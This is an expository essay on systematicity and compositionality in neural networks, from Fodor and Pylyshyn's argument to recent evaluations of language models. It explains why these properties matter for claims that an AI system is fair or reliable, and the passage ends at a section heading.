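# Systematicity and Compositional Generalisation in Neural Networks, and What They Mean for Claims of Fairness and Reliability

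## What systematic behaviour is and why claims about AI systems depend on it

Systematicity is the tendency of a system that handles some inputs correctly to also handle others made of the same parts in the same kinds of arrangement. Human language use is highly systematic. For example, a person who understands "Sandy loves the puppy" also understands "the puppy loves Sandy" without being taught it separately. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI systems for language, are systematic too. The answer matters because people who call such a system fair or reliable are making a claim about far more inputs than anyone has tested, and they assume the system will handle the untested inputs as it handled the tested ones.

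In a recorded Stanford lecture, *Behavioral Evaluation of NLU Models, Part 3* (2023), linguistics professor Christopher Potts described testing a sentiment classifier he had built, a program that labels sentences as, for example, positive or negative. He thought it was pretty good. In "The bakery sells a mean apple pie", "mean" is slang for very good, so the right label is positive. The classifier gave that label, both for this sentence and for "They sell a mean apple pie". Potts began to think that the model had learned this unusual sense of the word. But when he changed the subject to "she" and then to "he", the classifier labelled both sentences negative.

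Two errors on a rare slang word would not be remarkable by themselves. A classifier that got all four sentences wrong would score worse, but its user could identify the problem (it lacks the slang sense of "mean"), predict the same error for "My uncle sells a mean apple pie", and probably fix it with more examples. Potts's classifier cannot be described this way, and its user cannot predict what it would do with the sentence about the uncle. No speaker of English expects a singular pronoun to change what "mean" says about a pie, so hardly anyone would think to test for it. The errors also cast doubt on the two correct answers, which cannot have come from a stable sense of the word.

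The classifier failed on both "she" and "he", so this was not a case of gender bias. If it had failed only on "she", the same sort of fault would have been gender bias. The four sentences also don't show what caused the fault. Potts warns in Stanford's *Behavioral Eval of NLU Models, Pt 2* (2023) that a failed test may reveal a gap in the training data rather than a weakness in the model's design. The pattern is not limited to one old classifier. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) describes a network that was trained specifically to be systematic but still interprets one string correctly and fails on a slightly modified version of it.

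### Networks, data and scores

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters, most of which are weights. Training repeatedly compares the network's outputs on example inputs with the desired outputs and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. The developers choose the general form of the function and the data, but they do not write the rule that the finished network follows. Between input and output, the network computes internal states as vectors, which are lists of numbers. These numbers have no labels such as "subject" or "praise", so finding out what a state represents takes a separate investigation.

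Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", their example model assigns probabilities of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Large language models learn to predict tokens from enormous amounts of text during pretraining. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. Most such models are transformers, networks in which each layer updates a token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. A user can turn a language model into a sentiment classifier by putting a sentence and a question about it into the prompt, since a likely continuation of a question is an answer. The apple pie problem can therefore arise for these models too.

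In *Analysis methods in NLP*, Potts lists the steps of a standard evaluation. Developers create a dataset by a single process and split it into training and test data with no items in common. They build the system on the training data, measure its accuracy on the test data only after all development is over, and report the result as an estimate of the system's capacity to generalise. The test items are new to the system but "in distribution", because they come from the same process as the training items. Inputs from any other process are "out of distribution". Potts points out in Stanford's *Behavioral Evaluation of NLU Models, Part 1* (2023) that readers will take the published score for the accuracy they can expect in free use, although the world is not a single homogeneous process. A test set of ordinary restaurant reviews may contain the slang sense of "mean" once or never, so a classifier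 with the apple pie fault can score very well on it.

For a classifier, accuracy is the share of labels that are right. When the output is a sequence, researchers often measure exact matches, counting an item as correct only if the whole sequence is right. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SCAN, an artificial command language, in which "jump opposite left and walk thrice" calls for the actions LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. A network that outputs WALK only twice gets five actions right but scores zero for the item. Because the measure is so strict, a low score does not by itself show whether a network has missed the rule for "thrice" or just occasionally drops a step.

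### From grammars to transformers

The early language systems did not raise these worries. SHRDLU, which carried out typed commands about toy blocks around 1970, and Chat-80, which answered questions about geography, used grammars that their programmers had written. Such a grammar has a list of words with their meanings, and rules for deriving the meaning of a phrase from the meanings of its parts. In the Stanford lecture's example, "Every student admired the idea", the words determine the meanings of "every student" and "admired the idea", and those two meanings determine the meaning of the sentence. Linguists call this principle compositionality. In such a grammar, "sells a mean apple pie" has a meaning that does not depend on its subject, and one rule joins it to any subject. The apple pie fault could occur only if somebody wrote it in. Potts describes these systems as compositional by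 design, so nobody wondered whether they were. Their weakness was that a hand-written grammar handles only the constructions its programmers thought of.

The design disappeared gradually. Later semantic parsers, programs that translate sentences into logical formulas, kept a compositional grammar and learned only the weights on its rules, which they used to rank possible analyses of a sentence. The tree-structured networks introduced with the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences with sentiment labels, replaced symbols with vectors but kept the syntactic tree. A learned function computes each parent node's vector from those of its children, up to the root of the tree.

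Potts regards these networks as arguably compositional, but they guarantee less than a grammar does. The vector for "sells a mean apple pie" is the same whether the subject is "she" or "the bakery". But the function that combines this vector with the subject is learned, and the network's design does not prevent it from giving a positive label for one subject and a negative label for the other.

A transformer has no tree either. Because every token's vector can draw on those of other tokens, what "mean" contributes to the result may depend on "apple pie", on "she", or on a comma. The task requires some of this dependence, since "mean" is praise before "apple pie" and a complaint before "landlord". But the design does not separate the dependences that matter from those that should make no difference, so training has to do that, and it may do it well. Potts holds that transformers have no built-in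 guarantee of compositionality or systematicity, and that if they turn out to have learned systematic solutions anyway, this is an amazing discovery about what learning from data alone can achieve.

### What a claim of fairness or reliability asserts

Let f be a classifier and X the set of all restaurant reviews it might receive. The claim "this classifier is reliable on restaurant reviews" means that f(x) is the correct label for every x in X. The claim "this classifier treats women and men alike" means that f(x) = f(x′) for every x in X, where x′ is the same review with the words for women and men exchanged. (Some other notions of fairness compare error rates between groups.) Tan, Joty and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems*, combine the two claims when they ask whether language systems can "reliably treat different demographics fairly".

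Both statements begin with "for every", but the evidence for each is a finite list of inputs on which somebody ran the model. Even for very simple sentences, the possible inputs can far outnumber the tested ones. Suppose every sentence consists of a subject, the words "sells a", an adjective and a product, with 1,000 subjects, 100 adjectives and 1,000 products to choose from. That makes 100 million sentences, so a large test of 10,000 would cover only one in ten thousand.

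One failure is enough to refute a claim about every input, but passing tests on a sample cannot prove it. In Stanford's *Analysis Methods for NLU, Part 1* (2023), Potts points out that testing can reveal that a model has a harmful social bias or is unsafe in some context, but testing alone cannot certify that it is free from bias or safe. People who generalise from a sample to all inputs also assume, usually without saying so, that the model is systematic, meaning that it handles untested inputs as it handled tested ones built from the same parts. Where this assumption holds, a few hundred well-chosen sentences can represent millions. It did not hold for Potts's classifier, so two correct answers about apple pie were no evidence about a third.

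A developer who says that a model handles "every" review correctly may mean only that it is right 98 per cent of the time on inputs like those in the test set. A random sample supports that claim, whether or not the model is systematic. But the sample supports it only for inputs from the same distribution, and the figure does not show which inputs the model gets wrong. If all the errors are in reviews that mention one small group of people, the model fails that group even though the 98 per cent figure is accurate.

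Claims about newer systems cover more than single sentences. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. It divides reliability into consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm that failures do. Robustness to rewording is closest to the apple pie case, because an agent that can deal with "cancel my subscription" ought to deal with "end my plan". The experimenters generated five paraphrases of each task and divided accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original wording, capping the ratio at 1. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Most coped well with injected technical faults, but many remained sensitive to superficial rewording, with modest improvement in the latest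 models. Overall reliability rose only slightly over the period, while accuracy rose substantially. The ratio may overstate robustness because it compares totals, so a model that fails ten tasks when they are paraphrased but gains ten others still gets a perfect score.

Claims about AI systems tend to become broader as people repeat them. Potts (2021), in *Reliable characterizations of NLP systems as a social responsibility*, contrasts several versions of one result. To a specialist, the result means that a model has surpassed an estimate of human performance on SQuAD, one question-answering dataset. The press reports that robots are better at reading than humans, and an executive wonders whether to automate the company's question answering. Potts's first rule for the field is "Do exactly what you said you would do", which he takes to require an accurate account of what a system does and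 does not do.

### Behaviour, explanation and guarantee

Debates about systematicity mix three questions that need separate answers. The first is about behaviour, and is whether the label stays positive when only the subject of the sentence changes. The second is about explanation, and is whether the network forms some internal state for "a mean apple pie" and reuses it whatever the subject, or produces its labels some other way. The third is whether there is a guarantee, meaning a reason besides test results why the label must be right for subjects nobody has tried.

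Vegner and colleagues distinguish behavioural from representational systematicity, and describe how a network can have one without the other. A network may pass a test by a shortcut that needs no structured internal states. It may also have well-structured states and still fail because a later component spoils their effect. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the distinction to large language models. It reports that, in their behaviour, the models can "to some extent" identify negation words, and the part of a sentence they govern, in sentences that were not among the examples in the prompt. We cannot tell from that result alone how the models do this, or whether they will keep doing it in the next sentence.

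In the 2023 Stanford lecture, Potts sought guarantees in an understanding of the causal mechanisms inside a model. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he still wants a serious long-term investment in interpretability research, but cannot point to a success story for it in AI safety. If his livelihood depended on judging the risk of a particular model, he writes, he would rely in the near term on massive adversarial testing, in which teams deliberately search for inputs that make the model fail.

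A fully systematic model may still be untrustworthy. In Luohan Academy's interview *Chris Potts*, Potts said that language models appear to be learning a mapping from linguistic forms to concepts, which will make their behaviour increasingly systematic. He added that this does not mean their behaviour will be more trustworthy, since people who understand what words mean are not always trustworthy either. A bias can also be systematic. Jurafsky and Martin observe that a model which repeatedly meets sentences like "The professor said that he" in training might learn to associate professors only with male pronouns. If it did so for every professor in every sentence, it would be both perfectly systematic and consistently unfair. An auditor could at least find this bias quickly, since a handful of sentences would expose it. A model that applied the association in only some sentences, for no identifiable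 reason, might pass the same audit.

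## Systematicity, compositionality and related notions defined

Most later work takes its definition of systematicity from Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper on human thought, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They call linguistic capacities systematic because being able to use some sentences is "intrinsically connected" to being able to use "certain other ones" (quoted in Potts's 2023 Stanford lecture). Vegner and colleagues put the definition in symbols. If a and b are objects and R is a relation, a person who can understand aRb can necessarily understand bRa. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John".

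A tourist who has memorised both sentences from a phrasebook has both abilities, but they are not "intrinsically" connected, because the tourist could have memorised only one of the sentences. The phrase "certain other ones" does not specify which sentences these are, and much of the later work on definitions tries to do so.

### Compositionality as a function

Compositionality is in the first place a property of a language, whereas systematicity is a property of whoever uses it. To say that the parts and their combination determine the meaning of the whole is to say that this meaning is a function of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives the standard formal version:

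m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ))

Here F is a syntactic rule that builds an expression out of the parts e₁ to eₖ, m assigns meanings to expressions, and G combines the meanings of the parts. If F joins a subject to a verb phrase, then the same G must produce the meanings of "Caesar conquered Gaul" and "Cicero conquered Gaul". It follows that replacing a part with a synonym doesn't change the meaning of the whole expression, so if "perspires" and "sweats" mean the same, "Sally perspires" and "Sally sweats" do too.

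A function only has to pair each input with a single output, and the pairings need not follow any pattern. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* shows this with three French sentences, two of them given invented meanings. "Le chien aboie" keeps its real meaning, that the dog barks, but "Le chat aboie" means that the cat dances and "Le chat pue" means that the skunk eats. This language is compositional because no combination of parts and structure has two meanings. But it is not systematic, since nobody could work out one of the sentences from the other two. Potts's sentiment classifier also meets the formal definition. "She" and "the bakery" differ in meaning, so a function may return "negative" for one subject and "positive" for the other.

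Some philosophers therefore require a function that comes with a procedure by which a person could work out the meaning of the whole in a finite number of steps. This requirement is still weak because it places almost no limits on the rules. Even a finite list satisfies it, since looking up an entry is a procedure.

Systematicity can also hold without compositionality. Suppose that in some language a verb has a more intense meaning whenever it starts with the same sound as its subject, so that "the dog digs" means that the dog digs furiously, while "the hound digs" means only that it digs. Speakers who know this rule can understand every recombination of the words they know. But if "dog" and "hound" are synonyms, swapping them changes the sentence's meaning, so the language is not compositional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another possibility, in which someone who already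 understands "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" might use the meanings of those whole sentences, and not just of their parts, to understand "the dog is awake".

Potts prefers systematicity partly for this reason. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, define it distributionally, by which words can occur in the same places. If you know what "the kitten sleeps" means, and you know that "kitten" and "puppy" are related in the relevant ways, then you know what "the puppy sleeps" means. Compositionality could explain this pattern, but the pattern does not entail it. In the lecture, Potts calls systematicity "arguably more general" because it allows for things that are systematic in an important way but not strictly compositional. Potts (2019) went further in an earlier talk to linguists, *Compositionality or generalization?*, saying that compositionality is too constraining when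 a system learns its semantic representations from data.

In another respect, compositionality constrains too little. The logician Wlodek Zadrozny proved in 1994 that one can encode any assignment of meanings m, however irregular, in a compositional assignment μ. For all strings s and t, μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t)), where s.t is s followed by t, and μ(s)(s) = m(s), so the old meanings can be recovered from the new ones. The result depends on the freedom to replace the meanings of simple words with more elaborate objects. Nefdt and Potts point out that an analysis can be compositional without being good. Given Zadrozny's result, an evaluator who calls a model compositional conveys very little without specifying the parts, the rules and the kind of meaning.

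### Hadley's degrees of systematicity

In 1994 Robert Hadley made Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition testable on a learner. His degrees of systematicity depend on where in a sentence each word appeared during training. Vegner and colleagues base their survey on his scheme and illustrate it with the test sentence "Mary loves John".

Suppose the training data contain "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", and the test sentence is "Mary loves John". The learner has seen "Mary" as a subject and "John" as an object, so only the combination is new. A learner that handles sentences like this has weak systematicity.

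Quasi-systematicity extends the ability to sentences with embedded clauses, such as "Jim knows that Mary loves John", which contains the earlier test sentence. A quasi-systematic learner can process this sentence if the main clause and the embedded clause each have the same structure as sentences in the training data, and if simple sentences in that data had "Mary" as a subject and "John" as an object.

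If the training data excludes "Mary loves Jim" and every other sentence with Mary as the subject, the learner sees "Mary" only after the verb. A learner that still understands "Mary loves John" has used the word in a new position, and one that can do this in both simple and embedded clauses has strong systematicity. Hadley thought this degree comes closest to what people do. For example, a child who has only heard "look at the axolotl" can say "the axolotl is asleep".

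The training data thus determine whether "Mary loves John" tests weak or strong systematicity. Vegner and colleagues conclude that researchers may have to limit claims of strong systematicity to models they train themselves, because they usually cannot see what a large pretrained model was trained on.

The degrees of systematicity are also related to productivity, the ability to handle inputs longer or more deeply nested than any in training. Vegner and colleagues conjecture that weak systematicity gives no productivity, because a longer sentence must put at least one word in a new position. Quasi-systematicity would give productivity for some sentences, and strong systematicity would give full productivity.

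### Five properties and a word-level notion

In 2020, Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues proposed a broader scheme that divides compositional behaviour into five separately testable properties: systematicity, productivity, substitutivity, localism and overgeneralisation.

Systematicity in this scheme is the ability to recombine known parts and rules. A learner that has seen "red apple" and "fast car" should understand "red car" without having seen it. The test combines parts that each occur in the training data but never together, and Vegner and colleagues think it tests only for systematicity of Hadley's weak degree. To test productivity, Hupkes and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to eight operations and tested them on sequences of nine or more. Substitutivity means that replacing a part with a synonym, such as "perspires" with "sweats", preserves the meaning of the whole.

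Localism is the idea that the meaning of an expression depends only on what its immediate parts mean and the rule that joins them. If "biblioklept" means the same as "book thief", then under localism "book thieves steal" and "biblioklepts steal" must mean the same, because their immediate parts do. If meaning is global, the two sentences may differ, because the meaning of the first can also depend on "book" and "thieves" separately.

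Overgeneralisation means applying a rule to an exception. For example, a trenchcoat is a kind of coat, but a turncoat is a traitor, so a learner that takes a turncoat for a coat has overgeneralised. This mistake may be a sign that the learner has picked up a rule.

Not everyone accepts all five as marks of compositionality. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, leave out productivity because no finite set of observations can establish an unbounded ability. They leave out localism because a system that computes meanings globally still satisfies the definition of compositionality, so a test of localism checks for one way of composing meanings rather than for composition itself. Their objection to productivity does not seem to justify leaving it untested. If a model trained on eight operations fails on nine, that failure is informative, even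 though success would not prove that the model can handle every length.

*Probing Linguistic Systematicity* (Sinha, Goodwin and O'Donnell, 2020) instead defines systematicity for single words. A model generalises systematically in this sense if units such as words contribute consistently to the meanings of the sentences in which they appear. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already said something similar, that in a systematic language a word makes "approximately the same semantic contribution" wherever it occurs. This definition describes the apple pie errors more directly than the one about pairs of sentences. The word "mean" contributed praise after "they" and a complaint after "she", so that is the word to investigate. The paper tested systems on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and found that some perform well overall without being systematic.

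### Behaviour and representation

The definitions so far concern what a system does with its inputs. Fodor and Pylyshyn sought to explain such behaviour through mental representations, which they thought must have reusable parts in a definite structure. The parts alone are not enough. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider a system that represents "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" as an unordered set of features: John as agent, loves, Mary as patient, Bill as agent, hates, Sally as patient. The same set would represent "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", so it does not record whom each person loves or hates.

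Vegner and colleagues compare representational and behavioural systematicity with the linguist's distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge. Behaviour is evidence of competence only if the task requires that competence. They cite research on animals as a warning. Psychologists used to test whether an animal grasped the relations "same" and "different" by showing it a pair of items, such as two red shapes, and asking it to choose between a matching and a non-matching pair. Later experiments showed that certain animals solved the task without needing these relations, by responding to how much variety a set of items contained.

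If a model passes a test that requires systematicity and that no such shortcut can solve, Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that it has systematic representations. Vegner and colleagues want researchers to examine the model's internal states before accepting this. A model that passed without systematic representations would be a major theoretical result, because it would answer the 1988 argument that networks do not explain systematicity. A model that fails such a test may still have systematic representations, as in an experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) that the survey cites. They trained a transformer on a task with hidden variables and could read the values of those variables from its internal states. The model still failed on out-of-distribution tasks because it did not use this information. It succeeded after the experimenters added a component that took the variables as direct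 input.

Nefdt and Potts make a finer, three-way division for human language, which also applies to models. In process compositionality, a speaker carries out computations that match the compositional analysis. In state compositionality, the structure of an expression merely allows such an analysis. In outcome compositionality, only the input and output look compositional. "Better late than never" has a compositional analysis, but people may use it as a memorised whole. Nefdt and Potts believe that large language models seem to reach process compositionality in at least some instances, which would help explain their success with new expressions.

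Dhar and colleagues compared behaviour and internal states in the same models. They chose phrases that consist of an adjective and a noun, and used three tests:

- AddOne tests substitutivity, by inserting an adjective into a sentence. "The runner set a new record" implies "The runner set a record", but "The alleged thief was arrested" does not imply "The thief was arrested".
- PLANE tests systematicity. A red car is a car and a vehicle, and it is also a red vehicle. A small elephant is an elephant and an animal, but it is not a small animal.
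- CompComb tests overgeneralisation with 45 hand-made triples such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat". The model has to judge which of the two longer words is closer in meaning to the noun.

The experimenters tested three models from each of four families: a base model, the same model after further training to follow instructions, and a larger model. The table gives the scores in that order. The AddOne and PLANE results are F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms on a scale up to 100. The CompComb results are percentages of correct choices.

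| Model family | AddOne | PLANE | CompComb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 77.97 / 18.01 / 78.49 | 36.70 / 33.73 / 35.35 | 66.67 / 72.59 / 45.93 |
| CodeLlama | 78.49 / 75.36 / 54.92 | 33.33 / 42.67 / 33.33 | 95.56 / 71.11 / 93.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 77.58 / 20.87 / 12.62 | 33.33 / 34.57 / 38.14 | 77.04 / 73.34 / 71.11 |
| Gemma 2 | 78.49 / 29.61 / 59.76 | 33.33 / 33.33 / 36.84 | 77.04 / 73.33 / 45.19 |

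Neither larger size nor instruction training consistently improved scores, and on AddOne and CompComb both often lowered them. For AddOne and PLANE, Dhar and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the right answer from the models' internal states at every fifth layer. For CompComb, they measured whether the vector for "coat" was closer to the vector for "trenchcoat" than to the one for "turncoat". These results were much steadier than the models' answers and were above chance across models and layers. For AddOne and PLANE, they typically peaked in the middle layers. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode compositional information but do not reliably turn it into correct answers.

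That conclusion may well be right, but some of the models may not have been doing the task at all in the form of the prompt. Five of the twelve PLANE scores are exactly 33.33, which a model would get by giving the same answer to every item if half the items called for each answer. Three AddOne scores are also identical to two decimal places, which would be unlikely if the models' answers depended on the content of each sentence. The probes also had the advantage of training on labelled examples of the task. In CompComb, a model could place "trenchcoat" near "coat" because it learned "trenchcoat" as a single word, without composing anything. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. The models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the abilities of current systems.

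### Hard cases for the definitions

Idioms break substitutivity. "Kick the bucket" can mean "die", while "kick the pail" cannot, although "bucket" and "pail" are synonyms. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted idioms as exceptions. This can be defended on the grounds that speakers learn each idiom separately, so idioms don't threaten the claim that people understand new phrases through their parts. But some idioms can be varied. Nefdt and Potts mention "pull legal strings", in which "legal" modifies part of the idiom "pull strings" in a regular way. There are also open-ended patterns, such as "cried her eyes out" and "laughed her head off", and people may be able to understand new instances of these without working out the meaning from the words. A model that read every idiom literally would follow the rules more uniformly than any person does, but it would misunderstand English. A model should instead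 know the exceptions and treat their variants as speakers do.

Adjectives raise a different problem because their contribution often depends on context. "Small" implies one size in "small elephant" and another in "small mouse", but it is still systematic because the same rule, roughly "small for a thing of this kind", applies to both. The rule also explains why a small elephant is not a small animal. Consistency in the sense of Sinha and colleagues must therefore allow a word's contribution to vary, provided it varies in a regular way. "Green leaf" is harder to explain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, depending on the conversation, it can mean a leaf that is green on the outside, green on the inside, or normally green but not now. Some philosophers propose that the phrase contains an unspoken element that takes its value from the context, as "he" does, which would preserve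 compositionality. Systematicity does not require such an element, as long as people interpret "green stem" the way they interpret "green leaf" in the same conversation.

Reversing a sentence can produce something odd or ungrammatical. "Baseball loves Jenny" is odd, but anyone who understands "Jenny loves baseball" can say what it would mean, so the pair fits the definition. Reversing "she loves him" gives "him loves she", which is ungrammatical. The pronouns have to change form as well as place, to give "he loves her". So bRa has to be the sentence in which a and b exchange roles, even when that changes the words as well as their order.

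*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* gives the artificial example of a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The easiest way to store it is probably as a list of four unanalysed items with their meanings. A system with this list is perfectly behaviourally systematic, since it understands every sentence in the language. But the list does not explain why it is complete. If someone deletes bRa, the remaining three items make just as good a list, and the system now has what Fodor and Pylyshyn called a punctate mind, one that understands aRb but not bRa. If every speaker of the language turned out to have all four sentences, a theory that speakers combine a, b and R could explain why, but a theory that they store lists could not.

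With only four sentences, someone who wants to know whether the system is reliable can test them all and need not care how it works. The difference appears when the language grows. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a language invented by the philosopher Gareth Evans, with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker might know 20 word meanings and a rule for combining them, another might know 100 separate facts, and the two would agree about every sentence. To tell them apart, Evans introduced a new name, z, and asked whether a speaker who learns the sentence Fz then understands Gz and Hz.

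The same method works on the four-sentence language. Adding a new name, c, makes five more sentences possible: cRa, cRb, aRc, bRc and cRc. If a system that relies on a list is taught only cRa, its list grows to five entries, but it cannot interpret the other four new sentences. A system that combines parts needs only weak systematicity to interpret cRb after learning cRa, because it has already been taught sentences with c in the first position and b in the last. It needs strong systematicity to interpret aRc, bRc and cRc, because it has not been taught any sentence with c in the last position.

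### Is natural language itself systematic?

The philosopher Kent Johnson argued in 2004 that the premise of this discussion is doubtful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he points out that a claim of systematicity presupposes a natural way to sort all the expressions of a language into categories that do not overlap. Without such categories, it is unclear which expressions should be able to replace which. For example, "within an hour" and "without a watch" seem to have the same structure, but it is not obvious that everyone who understands them also understands "within a watch" and "without an hour". "Halfway closed" and "firmly believed" are ordinary phrases, but it is unclear what "halfway believed" would mean.

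Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz discussed systematicity in syntax in 2007. On a common understanding of systematicity, replacing an expression with any other of the same grammatical category leaves a sentence grammatical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this could be true only of a language whose syntax had no restrictions based on meaning or sound. English has many apparent exceptions. For example, "likely" and "probable" are both adjectives and mean nearly the same thing, but "The Spurs are likely to win" is grammatical and "The Spurs are probable to win" is not.

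One reply is to restrict the claim to well-formed recombinations. On this version, a speaker who knows what "farmers grow rice" and "nurses help children" mean will have no trouble with "nurses grow rice" or "farmers help children", and "probable to win" is no longer a counterexample because it is not well-formed. The restriction is reasonable, but it needs an independent way to decide what is well-formed. If the only evidence that a phrase is well-formed is that people understand it, the claim becomes circular.

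The restriction also does not cover every case. A person may know what "natural disaster" and "wine selection" mean and still not know what "natural selection" means, although the phrase is grammatical. A defender can say that people learn the meaning of "natural selection" separately, as they do with an idiom. That is plausible for one technical term, but it becomes less convincing as the list of exceptions grows. Some linguists, known as construction grammarians, think that semi-fixed patterns such as "X takes Y for granted" are so common that they form the core of language, with fully compositional phrases at the edge.

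Fodor and Pylyshyn can concede much of this. They claimed only that a word makes approximately the same contribution to each expression it occurs in, and their argument requires only that people be systematic over a large part of language. Tests of neural networks can allow for the exceptions by using only recombinations on which speakers agree. A model that cannot interpret "within a watch" has not failed at anything that people can do. Potts's classifier did fail, because English speakers have no doubt about the meaning of "mean" in "she sells a mean apple pie".

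## The argument that neural networks do not guarantee systematicity

Two theories of the mind were competing in the 1980s. According to the older one, thinking consists of operations on symbols, much as in an ordinary computer program. According to the other, connectionism, the mind is a neural network that keeps its knowledge in the weights between simple units. Fodor and Pylyshyn used systematicity to defend the older theory, which they called Classical. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

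1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Symbol systems explain it by default, because the two thoughts have the same parts and the same rules build both.
4. Networks do not explain it, because a network that can represent one of the thoughts need not be able to represent the other.
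5. Therefore networks either fail as a theory of the mind or merely implement a symbol system, which is then the real theory.

To show the difference between the theories, Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". One machine writes expressions on a tape and, whenever it finds one of the form P&Q, writes P. The expression "A&B" contains "A" as a part, so the same rule works for "C&D" and for much longer expressions. The other machine is a small network in which one node stands for A&B and passes activity to separate nodes for A and B. The node has no parts, even though its label "A&B" does. To infer C from C&D, the network needs more nodes and connections.

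Nothing in a neural network's design guarantees that it can make closely related inferences. A network could infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", or it could make such inferences only from premises it acquired on Tuesdays. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that connectionism treats thoughts as a list, which could contain any collection of items. They think real minds, including those of animals, have no such gaps. They were prepared to bet that few animals can learn to pick the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle but cannot learn to pick the reverse.

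An older argument for symbols started from productivity. If people can understand unlimited numbers of sentences with a finite brain, they must build the meaning of each sentence from its parts. Connectionists could reject this argument by denying that human abilities are unlimited. The argument from systematicity reaches the same conclusion from a weaker premise, since it concerns only short sentences that everyone understands.

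Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically and that networks can implement symbol systems. They pointed out that connectionists could adopt a policy of building networks that have a node for bRa whenever they have one for aRb. But they argued that such a policy would not explain systematicity unless some mechanism enforced it, just as listing every sentence in the four-sentence language does not explain why the list is complete. A network that passed every behavioural test would therefore not refute their argument.

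### Competence and performance

One objection is that people are less systematic than the argument assumes. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland gave the example "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which is grammatical but hardly anyone can follow. They inferred that a theory of language does not need a mechanism that handles such sentences perfectly. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, add that people often rely on heuristics where a symbol system would apply a rule. For example, people's knowledge of the world interferes with their judgement of whether an argument is logically valid.

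The standard reply separates competence from performance. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a person's knowledge of language can be fully general even though limited memory and attention prevent its full use. Their evidence is that people do better with more time, stronger motivation, or pencil and paper, none of which teaches them any grammar. People also easily understand "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", even when more such clauses follow, so clauses within clauses are not the problem in themselves. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* gives an everyday example: a person who once had an unpleasant experience with someone called Bill may react oddly to "Ann introduced Bill to Claire", but this does not mean they cannot understand it.

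Defenders of networks can use the same reply. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that memory limits may explain at least some of the failures of networks on long inputs. But the reply needs independent evidence in each case, such as the evidence that people do better with pencil and paper. Memory limits would not explain why Potts's sentiment classifier got "The bakery sells a mean apple pie" right but failed when the subject was "she", which makes the sentence shorter. And someone who relies on a model's answers depends on its performance, whatever its competence.

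### Symbol systems with gaps

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa objected that symbol systems do not explain systematicity either, because they can be unsystematic. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* shows how to construct such a system. Let I(a, b, c) mean that Ann introduced Bill to Claire. An ordinary rule allows any term in any place, but a contrived rule allows only a in the first place and only b or c in the other two. A system with the contrived rule can represent that Ann introduced Bill to Claire but not that Bill introduced Ann to Claire. It still has symbols, parts and rules, so these alone do not rule out a punctate mind.

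The usual answer is that symbol systems are systematic "by default", because the contrived rule is more complex than the ordinary one and a theorist would need a special reason to adopt it. Steven Phillips and William Wilson found this answer unsatisfying. In 2014 they used category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings between them, to specify which symbolic theories must be systematic.

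The answer has some force, since scientists normally prefer an explanation that needs no special assumptions. But it weakens the contrast with networks, because it makes systematicity the simplest option for a symbol system rather than the only one, and a connectionist might be able to claim the same for networks. Every learner has an inductive bias, which makes it prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. If training reliably led networks to systematic solutions, they would be systematic by default too. According to Griffiths and colleagues, new architectures alone have not achieved this. They cite several studies in which networks trained on perfectly systematic data did not generalise systematically.

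### Tensor products

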